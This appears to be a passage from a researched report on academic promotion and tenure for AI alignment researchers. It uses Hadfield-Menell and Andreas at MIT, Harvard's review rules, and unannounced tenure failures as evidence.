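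Casper has done both kinds of work. According to his Harvard Kennedy School profile, he was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, and his research has won several honours, including a best paper award at a workshop on machine learning safety. Under a rule like Arizona State's, his work before coming to Harvard would count for less than his work after, though the Kennedy School may have a different rule.

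### Promotions at MIT

Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor, but he probably doesn't have tenure. His department announced his promotion, effective 1 July 2025. A separate notice, MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces Promotions*, lists the seven people who became associate professors with tenure on that date, and he isn't among them. He also isn't on MIT AeroAstro's list of the ten engineering professors who received tenure in 2026.

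The promotion still matters, because MIT would have had to let Hadfield-Menell go if it had neither promoted nor reappointed him. It also came at a normal time. MIT EECS's *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships* reports that he and four colleagues received chairs for junior faculty, effective July 2021. All five appear in the 2025 announcement, so there is no sign that working on alignment slowed his promotion.

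Hadfield-Menell has also been open about working on alignment. Schmidt Sciences' page *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* lists a 2022 fellowship for early-career researchers and describes his focus as "agent alignment", the problem of acting consistently with someone else's goals. On his own page, he writes that he works on AI alignment, including the internals of AI systems and learning from human feedback. This shows that he could be promoted while using the label, but not that the label helped.

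Jacob Andreas, who works on natural language processing in the same department, is further along. He joined MIT in 2019, and MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2023 promotions* lists his move to associate professor without tenure. He received tenure on 1 July 2026, according to *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*. If Hadfield-Menell keeps the same pace, he will get tenure in July 2028. Under the normal eight-year limit, he has until 2029.

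Professors often get tenure for safety-relevant research that goes by another name, and Andreas is an example. The department describes his aims as understanding the computational basis of language learning and building systems that learn from human guidance. The second aim is close to alignment, and safety researchers could use much of his work. But the department presents him as a specialist in language, so his tenure is weak evidence of how it would treat someone who made safety the main argument for promotion.

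Associate professors do not always have tenure. At Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they have fixed appointments, and the university should ordinarily complete their promotion review by the end of the second-to-last year, according to Harvard FAS's *Chapter 4A*. Harvard also let many junior professors postpone that review by a semester or a year because of Covid-19. Counting every associate professor as tenured will therefore overstate how many safety researchers have passed, and a late review is not necessarily a bad sign, since the pandemic may have caused the delay.

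MIT's decisions are also limited evidence about other universities. Steinhardt at Berkeley, Veitch at Chicago and Sharon Li at Wisconsin work under different rules, and two of the three are statisticians, whose colleagues may have different ideas of what counts as a contribution.

### Failures that nobody announces

Universities publish the names of people they promote but almost never those they turn down. MIT's confidentiality rules are unusually strict. People involved in a School of Science case may not discuss it with outsiders, and candidates never learn the votes or who wrote the letters, whatever the outcome.

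Promotion announcements leave out candidates who fail, and an old figure from MIT suggests how many that is. About 75% of candidates there passed the first promotion, to associate professor without tenure, according to The Tech's *The road to getting tenure at MIT* (2010), citing a university report on race and diversity. If 20 assistant professors came up at that rate, the university would announce 15 promotions and omit the other five candidates. The figure is 16 years old and covers every subject, so it can't show how safety researchers do, and it doesn't count those who fail at the later tenure stage.

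Some people also leave before the first promotion. A department can decide not to reappoint an assistant professor, or one who expects a bad result can resign before the review begins. MIT gives at least 12 months' written notice to junior professors who have been there for two years or more, which is long enough to find another job. For a safety researcher, that job could well be at an AI company, with better pay and access to larger models. An outsider would see the same announcement whether the professor had been turned down or preferred the company.
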